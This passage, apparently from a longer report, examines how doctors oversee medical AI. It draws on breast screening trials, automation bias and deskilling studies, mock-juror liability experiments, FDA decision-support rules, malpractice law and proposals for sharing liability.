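Software cannot sway a radiologist who works independently of it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 55,581 women, did not know the software's results. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the software found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did, and the software alone found 2 percent fewer. Both results were "non-inferior", meaning not worse than those of two radiologists by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance.

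These figures suggest that a radiologist adds something to the software, but the difference is small and might be due to chance. Even when the software read alone, radiologists met to discuss each scan it flagged before anyone recalled the woman.

Studies of other arrangements mostly favour AI too. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, software support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a rise from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 in a German study of 463,094 women, with almost no change in recalls. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging the Korean and Swedish trials because they addressed different questions. A result for one arrangement is weak evidence about another, even if both use the same software.

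### The Swedish MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in southwest Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a computer randomly assigned each woman to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total.

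The software also marked suspicious spots, but the researchers told the radiologists to finish their own reading before turning the marks on. This is a sensible guard against seeing only what the software has marked. The radiologists saw the risk score from the start, and the researchers hoped it would make them more alert to cancer in high-risk scans and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones.

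Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final results after following the women for two years. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They include cancers that the readers missed and cancers that grew afterwards. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number in each group:

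| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% | 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, and it recalled hardly any more healthy women. The fall in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, is less certain. The data are consistent with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. That range just excludes a 20 percent increase, the limit the trial set for concluding that AI was not unacceptably worse.

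Screening with AI also found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught, and a few might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths, so it can't show how many lives the earlier detection saved.

The radiologists in the AI group often overruled the software. It gave 655 scans its highest warning, and the researchers had told the radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. The radiologists recalled only 38.9 percent, or about 255 women, and dismissed about 400 warnings. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should have the final decision.

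The dismissals must have spared many healthy women further tests. Whether the radiologists were right overall depends on how many of the 400 had cancer. MASAI also had no group in which the software decided alone, so although it shows that software can improve on a pair of radiologists, it can't show how much a radiologist adds to the software.

The trial used one brand of software in one national programme, and 11 of its 16 radiologists each read more than 5,000 screening scans a year. A hospital with less experienced radiologists might get a different result.

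### Readers who follow wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how radiologists respond when software misleads them. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

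| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the AI gave bad advice, they resisted it better than their juniors but were still wrong more than half the time.

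The experiment shows that a qualified doctor with time to look can fail to correct a machine, but not how often this happens in hospitals. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the suggested ratings were wrong far more often than those from real screening software, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment also compared ratings of different scans, so the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate.

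An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews avoids that last problem because the same people read the same scans with and without AI. Ten screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. On the cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. The software left these cancers unmarked, and the readers seem to have treated the lack of a mark as reassurance. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many software errors.

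Experience may protect readers better against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's blood vessels. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63 percent of readings without a false mark from the software, but in only 23 percent with one. Very experienced readers did so in 63 percent of readings either way. A study of nine readers can't guarantee how any particular radiologist will perform, but it supports giving the final decision to senior staff if anyone is to have it.

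Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors given deliberately wrong advice by a language model reasoned less accurately, even after a 20-hour course on AI. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken the course, so it could not show whether the training helped. In another experiment, wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. Hospitals have long dealt with juniors who defer to a mistaken consultant, and some of the same remedies may work, such as asking the junior for an opinion first.

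RSNA reports other possible safeguards, including showing readers how confident the software is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a mammography system that does this. It had a sensitivity of 93 percent, and 94.6 percent of the scans it cleared were free of cancer. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because fewer than 1 percent of the women in MASAI had cancer, so a program that cleared all of them would have been right more than 99 percent of the time. The test scans must have contained far more cancer than ordinary screening does. Both figures measure accuracy, not whether the system helps readers resist wrong suggestions, which only an experiment that included such suggestions could show.

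### When a veto helps

A doctor's veto reduces the number of errors only if she corrects more of the software's mistakes than she makes by overturning its correct calls:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*

Here *e* is the share of cases the software gets wrong, *c* is the share of those errors the doctor corrects, and *o* is the share of the software's correct calls she overturns.

Take some invented numbers. Software reads 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A doctor corrects 40 percent of the errors and overturns 3 percent of the correct calls:

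- Errors she corrects: 40% × 50 = 20
- Correct calls she spoils: 3% × 950 = 28.5, or about 28
- Errors that remain: 50 − 20 + 28.5 = 58.5

The veto makes things worse, although the doctor overturns only 3 percent of the software's correct calls. To break even, she would have to overturn no more than about 2.1 percent. If better software made only 10 errors and she still corrected 40 percent of them, that limit would fall to about 1 correct call in 250. A veto that helps today may therefore do harm after a software update, even if the doctor works as before.

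The Dratsch experiment allows a rough estimate of how often an AI must be wrong before human readers improve on it. The very experienced readers corrected 45.5 percent of the wrong suggestions and departed from 17.7 percent of the right ones. At those rates, they would improve a system only if it was wrong more than about 28 percent of the time. For the inexperienced readers, the threshold is about 51 percent. These thresholds are more a warning than a measurement, since a slightly different rating on the scale often makes no difference to the patient's care.

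Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose, to invent another figure, that missing one cancer is as bad as recalling 50 healthy women. The MASAI radiologists dismissed about 400 of the highest warnings, and by that standard they did more good than harm if no more than seven of those women had cancer. Someone who thought a missed cancer was ten times worse than that would want them to dismiss far fewer. Doctors, patients and health services can reasonably disagree about how much weight to give a missed cancer, but a hospital that sets a rule for overruling the software should state the weight it used.

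A hospital could require a second doctor to agree before anyone overrules the software. If the two doctors judge independently in the invented case of 50 errors, both would spot the error in 16 percent of the wrong cases (40% × 40%), which corrects 8. Both would overturn a correct call in only 0.09 percent of the others (3% × 3%), which adds about 1 error. The total would fall to about 43 errors, whereas letting one doctor overrule the software raised it.

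Real doctors see the same image and the same AI suggestion, so they will often make the same mistake, and the true benefit would be smaller. MASAI had a version of this safeguard, in which readers could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists.

### Difficult diagnoses

A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, but a diagnosis is harder to check when the evidence includes a patient's history, symptoms and blood tests. Microsoft published a study of such cases in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the company's system, MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis like a panel of doctors.

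On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time. General physicians were right 22 percent of the time without reference materials and 36 percent with them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage because each worked alone, while a real hospital would normally refer such puzzling cases to specialists or a team. Much of the system's advantage came from the underlying language models, and the arrangement of agents added to it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has planned a study at a Boston hospital. OpenAI's o1 has already outperformed physicians on real emergency cases, according to epocrates'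 *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

Microsoft's comparison did not test oversight, because no doctor reviewed the system's answers. Its results still suggest that an unrestricted veto is risky, since a physician who would find the right diagnosis in about a third of the cases could overrule a system that finds it in more than four fifths. A physician reviewing the system's answers may do better than these numbers suggest, because recognising a correct diagnosis is often easier than thinking of it, and she may have information about the patient that the system lacks.

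An earlier trial gives more direct but discouraging evidence. Sánchez describes how Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them consult GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Although GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, the doctors gained almost nothing from consulting it.

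The trial did not establish why. The doctors may have asked poor questions or rejected correct answers that went against their first impression. Sánchez suggests that a marked spot is easy to check, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, a doctor who is weaker than the software at diagnosis will also be a weak judge of when to overrule it. The trial involved only six cases and an old model, but newer models are more accurate, which leaves a doctor fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly overrule.

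### Whether doctors lose their skill

A veto is also less useful if the doctor loses the skill to use it well. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that operators lose skills they no longer practise. Radiologists who use AI still read scans every day, but they might start to search less carefully because the software searches too.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI can highlight the most common of these growths, called adenomas, on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors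 had an average of 28 years' experience, so the fall was not due to beginners failing to learn.

The fall is worrying, but the study can't show that AI caused it. The patients in the two periods were different, and some differences probably remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas after AI arrived as before, and cancer in slightly more patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

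A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more:

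| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate stayed higher after the AI was removed, mainly because the doctors who found the fewest polyps did few examinations in the last phase. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, almost no improvement remained. The experienced doctors' detection rate did not change significantly.

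This trial is a better test than the Polish study because it followed the same doctors through all three phases, but it doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are still statistically compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The trial also ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which the Polish study could include. Skill loss is therefore a real possibility, but it is not firmly established. A hospital could watch for it by having its doctors work without AI on some days and comparing what they find.

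### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

Even a doctor who knows when to overrule the software may be afraid to. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues studied how potential jurors judge radiologists who miss an abnormality. For their first study, published in *NEJM AI*, they recruited 1,334 American adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed lung cancer, and decided whether each was liable.

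Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that the researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, AI had either flagged the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 23 November 2026) reports that when AI had flagged an abnormality the radiologist missed, 72.9 percent of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7 percent in the cancer case. Participants were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had also missed the abnormality. They also blamed the radiologist less often when they knew the AI's error rate.

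Some extra blame is fair, because a radiologist who had a warning knew more than one who had none, and dismissing a reliable warning without a good reason is careless. But jurors hear only about a case in which the warning was right, not about the false alarms that the same radiologist correctly dismissed. In MASAI's AI group, only 338 of the 1,110 women recalled had cancer, even after radiologists had dismissed many of the software's warnings. A juror who knew that would more easily understand why a careful doctor might dismiss a warning. Courts should therefore let jurors hear the software's error rate, preferably for the kind of scan in dispute.

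A follow-up study in 2026 varied when the radiologist read the scan. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the radiologist again missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports 282 participants. Nearly 75 percent thought the single reading fell short of the radiologist's duty of care, compared with 53 percent for the double reading.

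The second look did not make the patient in this case any safer, because the radiologist made the same mistake both times, so jurors were rewarding visible care. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may also help patients, because it guards against automation bias, but the second look takes time. If it had doubled the time for each of the 61,248 readings in MASAI's AI group, the radiologists would have done more work than under ordinary double reading. A quick second look would take much less time, but it would still use up some of the time that AI saves.

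Both experiments asked people to judge a short written case. At a real trial, opposing experts would argue over whether a competent radiologist should have seen the bleed, and their testimony might outweigh any evidence about AI. The studies are therefore better evidence that an AI warning can influence jurors than of how often it would decide a real case.

The prospect of such a trial could still change how radiologists work. A radiologist who dismisses a false alarm spares a healthy woman some anxiety and perhaps a biopsy, but the patient will probably never know. If the alarm was real, the hospital's records will show that the software flagged the cancer and the radiologist overruled it. Ordering another test is therefore safer for the radiologist, even when it seems pointless. Bernstein told Axios he worries that AI will encourage this kind of defensive medicine, raising costs and making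 patients anxious. The American Medical Association has asked for laws to protect doctors when AI harms patients.

If the radiologists in MASAI had been too afraid to dismiss any of the software's highest-level warnings, they would have recalled about 400 more women, an increase of 36 percent. They would also have stopped correcting the software's false alarms, which was the main benefit of their veto. They would still have been responsible for every decision, even though the software's warnings would in effect have determined it.

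Sánchez calls the idea that AI increases defensive testing an untested hypothesis. Hospitals could check their own records for signs of it. If radiologists dismiss fewer AI warnings each year, and a shrinking share of the women they recall have cancer, fear of being sued is a likely reason.

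## Decision support software and the doctor's liability

American law, like the mock jurors who blamed radiologists for overruling AI, assumes that the doctor is responsible for the decision. Every state allows only licensed people to practice medicine. Federal law exempts much medical software from regulation if a clinician can check its advice. When a patient is harmed, a malpractice claim usually begins with what the doctor did. The doctor therefore has the final decision and much of the liability, even if she lacks the time or information to catch the software's mistakes.

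### The four criteria for unregulated software

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded some of it from the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate software outside that definition. To qualify, a program must meet all four of these criteria:

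- *Inputs.* It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
- *Information.* It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- *Recommendations.* It supports or advises a health professional on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- *Independent review.* Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

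Mammography software fails the first criterion, however clear its explanations are. A program that warns of a dangerous combination of drugs can meet all four criteria. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, adds that software relying only on discrete measurements, such as a single blood pressure reading, generally qualifies. CITI Program, a training organisation, says that under the third criterion software may inform or influence a clinician's judgement but may not replace or direct it.

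The requirement for independent review matters most for the doctor's responsibility. If a program recommends a lower dose of a drug and displays the patient's kidney results and the guideline it applied, the doctor can check the recommendation in a minute. But if the program was trained on a million patient records, she can't tell from a list of the factors it weighed most heavily whether it weighed them correctly.

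A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues suggests that explanations may do little to protect doctors from bad AI advice. They gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, together with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73 percent accurate. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. Software that reads X-rays would be a regulated device anyway, but unregulated programs could cause the same problem.

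The criterion also concerns what the maker intends, so a program can satisfy it even if every doctor in a busy clinic accepts the advice without opening the explanation.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, a program that offered only one recommendation was a medical device. The agency replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will now use "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules, when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. For example, if three antibiotics would treat an infection and the patient is allergic to two of them, the program may now name only the third.

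Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so the developer will often have to decide when only one option qualifies. If a patient's allergy record is ten years old and wrong, the doctor may never see the drugs that the program ruled out because of it, which gives her less reason to question the record.

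Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says that single-recommendation software can now count as a non-device, while Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* says that it technically remains a regulated product. Medmarc's reading fits the policy better, because the FDA would not need enforcement discretion over products it had no power to regulate. On that reading, the FDA could start enforcing the rules again without a new law from Congress.

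The new guidance no longer treats every risk score as disqualifying, according to Cooley. It also drops the rule that software for time-critical decisions automatically fails the third criterion, the National Law Review reports. Urgent software might still fail the fourth criterion, because a doctor with two minutes to act can hardly review the basis of a recommendation.

Covington reports that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that the statute did not support. Their objection had some basis, since the statute doesn't mention urgency or expressly require several options. But the FDA was reasonably concerned that hurried doctors would accept a single answer, and it had defended its older positions only a year before revising them. It made the revisions without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH)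 Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. It adds that the revised guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, presented the guidance as a way to promote AI innovation.

Makary also previewed a new risk-based framework for AI in January, according to the newsletter The Compliance Signal. Bettelheim (2026) reported for Axios, in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, that in November the FDA was still considering whether AI-enabled medical devices needed one. A framework for devices would not cover decision support software that is not legally a device, so patients harmed by that software would still depend mainly on the courts.

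### State laws that require a clinician

Some states go further and reserve certain decisions for licensed professionals. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting an algorithm deny care as medically unnecessary, and a physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in mental health care and required a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan AI generates. Texas lets doctors use AI in diagnosis but requires them to review the records it creates.

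The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, supports this approach. In June 2026 it adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool under physicians' oversight, and in November it opposed licensing AI as a physician, according to the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

Such laws establish who makes the decision but do not ensure that the clinician has time to make it well. To address this, a legislature could also require insurers to publish how long their reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software.

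### How a malpractice claim works

Malpractice is negligence by a professional. Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and a program that uses his history and blood results recommends sending him home. The doctor agrees, and he has a heart attack that night. To win compensation, he has to prove four things:

1. *Duty.* The doctor owed him care. This is rarely in dispute once she has begun to treat him.
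2. *Standard of care.* Expert witnesses tell the court what a reasonably competent emergency doctor would have done with the same information, including the program's advice.
3. *Breach.* The doctor fell below that standard, for example by overlooking an abnormal blood result.
4. *Causation.* Her carelessness probably caused his injury.

A claim can fail on causation even when the doctor was plainly careless. If the man had died, and prompt treatment would have saved only 40 of every 100 such patients, a court applying the usual test would find that he would probably have died anyway. Some states let the family claim for the lost chance of survival instead.

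These steps do not make following the software a defence or rejecting it a breach. But the standard of care may change as AI use becomes normal. Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*, reports that 81 percent of physicians use AI professionally, up from 38 percent in 2023. A patient might one day argue that a careful doctor would have consulted a diagnostic program. The survey only weakly supports that argument today, because professional use can include paperwork as well as diagnosis.

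NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, published by a malpractice insurance provider, finds little evidence of lawsuits over medical software and expects plaintiffs to face serious obstacles. It adds that few negligent injuries of any kind lead to a claim. But it warns that where there is little regulation, liability tends to take its place, and that one software error may affect many patients.

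### When the doctor follows or rejects the advice

The doctor's legal position depends on whether she accepts the program's advice and whether the advice is right. Advice is right if it is the best that can be given on the information available, even if the outcome is bad.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it | Usually no injury and no claim | Liable if a careful doctor would have noticed the mistake |
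| The doctor rejects it | Liable if a careful doctor would have accepted it | Usually no injury, and nobody sues |

Suppose a program wrongly tells a doctor to send a patient home, and she follows its advice. If the program used yesterday's blood test when today's, showing heart damage, was on her screen, she should have noticed, and a court will probably find her negligent. If the program had instead learned a false pattern from other hospitals' patients, and everything she could see looked normal, she may not have been negligent. The patient would then need to bring a claim against the hospital or the developer.

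Now suppose the program correctly recommends admitting him and she sends him home. The recommendation is in his records, and the mock-jury studies suggest it would count against her. She is negligent only if a careful doctor would have admitted him on all the evidence, so a note of her reasons would help. A note such as "Pain began after he lifted a sofa and eases when he rests his arm" would at least show a court that she made a judgement.

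When a doctor rejects wrong advice from decision support software, she may save the patient's life, but the case will not reach a court. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors overrule software well has to collect such cases itself.

Doctors can also risk liability by following good advice if it is unusual. A program might correctly recommend twice the normal dose of a drug for a patient with a rare metabolism. If the patient suffers a side effect, experts will testify that most doctors would have given the normal dose. The lawyers Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that the law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. This protects patients when the software's unusual advice is wrong, but it wastes much of the benefit of software that is better than ordinary practice.

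Doctors can reduce the risk somewhat. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and his colleagues advise doctors to learn when a program is reliable, to press their professional bodies to evaluate programs, and to insist that hospitals vet products before buying them. Professional bodies and hospitals can evaluate a program more thoroughly than a doctor treating an emergency patient because they can study hundreds of cases.

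### Sampson v. HeartWise and the developer's contract

A developer can defend itself by arguing that the doctor made the final decision. *Sampson v. HeartWise*, decided by the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023, was a wrongful-death case involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. According to Bettelheim, the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

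The first step of a negligence claim is to show that the defendant owed a duty of care. A company that supplies a tool on the understanding that doctors will decide can argue that it owed patients no such duty. NSO lists developers' duty to patients as one difficulty for plaintiffs when there is a human in the loop. American law already treats drug makers in a similar way, since in most states a maker that properly warns the prescribing doctor need not also warn the patient.

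The comparison with drugs also weakens the defence, because a drug maker has to give the doctor an adequate warning, whereas a clause about final decisions gives her no information about when the software fails. If a screening tool wrongly reports that a heart is normal and the doctor has no other evidence, she has no good basis for her final decision. The patient normally isn't a party to the agreement either, so although it can help show what the developer promised, it shouldn't by itself take away the patient's rights.

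The plaintiffs in the Florida Autopilot case overcame a similar defence by arguing that the car's design was defective, even though the driver knew he had to supervise. A patient's lawyers could likewise argue that a screening tool was defective, but they would first have to persuade the court that the software was a product.

The Alabama decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He was describing AI in general, and the trend may reach medicine more slowly because a licensed professional often stands between the company and the person harmed.

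### Who pays under an indemnity clause

Contracts can also move the cost after a court has divided the fault. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. Suppose a patient wins $1 million, and the court assigns 60 percent of the fault to the developer and 40 percent to the hospital:

- Without a clause, the developer pays $600,000 and the hospital $400,000.
- If the hospital has promised to indemnify the developer against all claims, the hospital pays the full $1 million.

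The patient receives the same amount as long as the hospital can pay, but the developer has lost a financial reason to correct the fault. It might still correct it to keep its customers, but they may not learn of the fault if the hospital settles the claim confidentially.

Some indemnities are reasonable. If a hospital ignores the developer's instructions and uses a program on children that was designed for adults, the hospital should pay for any resulting harm. A clause that also covers the developer's own mistakes is much harder to defend, especially when a small clinic had to accept the developer's standard terms. A large hospital chain may be able to negotiate a lower price in return, or make the developer indemnify it instead.

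Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted by Medical Brief, warns that the parties may blame one another and then sue over their indemnities. He adds that patients may struggle to learn how a program works, to propose a better design, or to prove that it caused a poor outcome. If a hospital and a developer have agreed in advance who pays, both may prefer to blame the doctor, and the patient has the least access to evidence against any of them.

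### What doctors, hospitals and device makers want

The AMA published a framework for clinical AI liability on 29 October 2026 (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. According to Vaidya (2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*), physicians should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when much of the system's development and use is outside their control. The framework also targets vendors' indemnity clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

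Bettelheim reports that the association went further in November, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants the law to make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under its proposal, a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

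The case for protecting doctors from liability is strongest when they are required to use the software, because they can't choose a better product or refuse a bad one. The AMA also describes a program that uses incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis to make a plausible recommendation that the doctor may be unable to verify. The night nurse whose program silenced an alarm was in much the same position.

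The AMA nevertheless wants doctors to keep authority over medical decisions while giving up some of the liability that has traditionally come with it. But the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, has issued principles that would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools, according to the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld, quoted in Law360. Ehrenfeld wanted shared liability, with responsibility falling on whoever could best reduce the harm. Cohen was also surprised by the federation's emphasis on doctors and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they choose or introduce AI badly.

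Some of this disagreement surfaced even in a panel on the AMA's work. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* reports that one speaker told doctors they were "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and, for that reason, wanted developers to disclose more.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their software performs, because faults in opaque software are hard to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. That objection is reasonable for a program that formats appointment letters, but monitoring is valuable for one that decides which patients a doctor sees first.

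Each group would leave much of the burden of finding errors to someone else. Their arguments can still be right, but each group's claims about what it cannot do deserve some suspicion.

### Whether liability should follow the power to prevent harm

Ehrenfeld's principle gives different answers for different mistakes:

| Mistake | Who can most easily prevent it |
|---|---|
| The program recommends ten times the usual dose | The doctor or pharmacist who sees the order |
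| It uses an outdated diagnosis | The hospital that connects it to the records, or a doctor who knows the patient |
| It misses more disease in one hospital's patients than in others | The developer through testing, and the hospital through monitoring |
| An update makes its advice worse | The developer |

The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals of a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an example of the difficulty in the third row. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines it along with other troubled systems. A 2021 study at the University of Michigan by Andrew Wong and colleagues found that the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all the hospital's patients. An individual doctor might notice many false alarms, but she could not have calculated the share of cases the model missed, whereas the hospital had the data to do so.

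Agyei proposes deciding before anything goes wrong who is responsible for choosing, testing, monitoring and correcting a system, and stresses that the law does not yet impose all of these duties. Assigning them in advance would make the principle easier to apply, because people tend to agree on who could have prevented an injury only once they know who was supposed to be watching for problems.

The main objection to a legal shield is that it would weaken the doctor's incentive to check the program's advice. If she will not be liable for accepting the advice but might be for rejecting it, she has a reason to accept it every time, even when the program recommends ten times the usual dose.

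Evidence from outside AI makes reducing doctors' liability less alarming than it sounds. Active-duty members of the US military long had no right to sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, although their families did. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in a 2019 study to estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced hospital spending by 5 percent without measurably worse results for patients. Doctors also have other reasons to be careful, because they care about their patients and can lose their licences, and most already have insurance that pays their damages. But the study did not involve doctors reviewing software, where the temptation to stop checking is stronger. Its measures could also have missed rare mistakes.

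The doctor's protection depends largely on what "used as intended" means. Under the FDA's fourth criterion, the doctor can review the basis of each recommendation. If intended use includes that review, a doctor who never does it gets no protection, so doctors still have a reason to check. But the developer writes the instructions and could require doctors to verify every output independently, in which case hardly any doctor would qualify for protection.

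A broad liability shield would also help careful doctors less than it appears. A doctor who took reasonable care isn't negligent under existing law, so the shield would mainly spare her a long lawsuit or a mistaken verdict. Careless doctors who technically followed the instructions would gain the most. A narrower law could protect a doctor who made the checks that her time and information allowed, and require the hospital to prove that it had given her enough of both.

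If a state protected doctors who used decision support software properly, and its courts accepted the developer's defence in *Sampson v. HeartWise* that the doctor had made the final decision, a patient could lose the claims against both. Legislators should not protect doctors without also limiting that defence.

### A proposed standard for oversight

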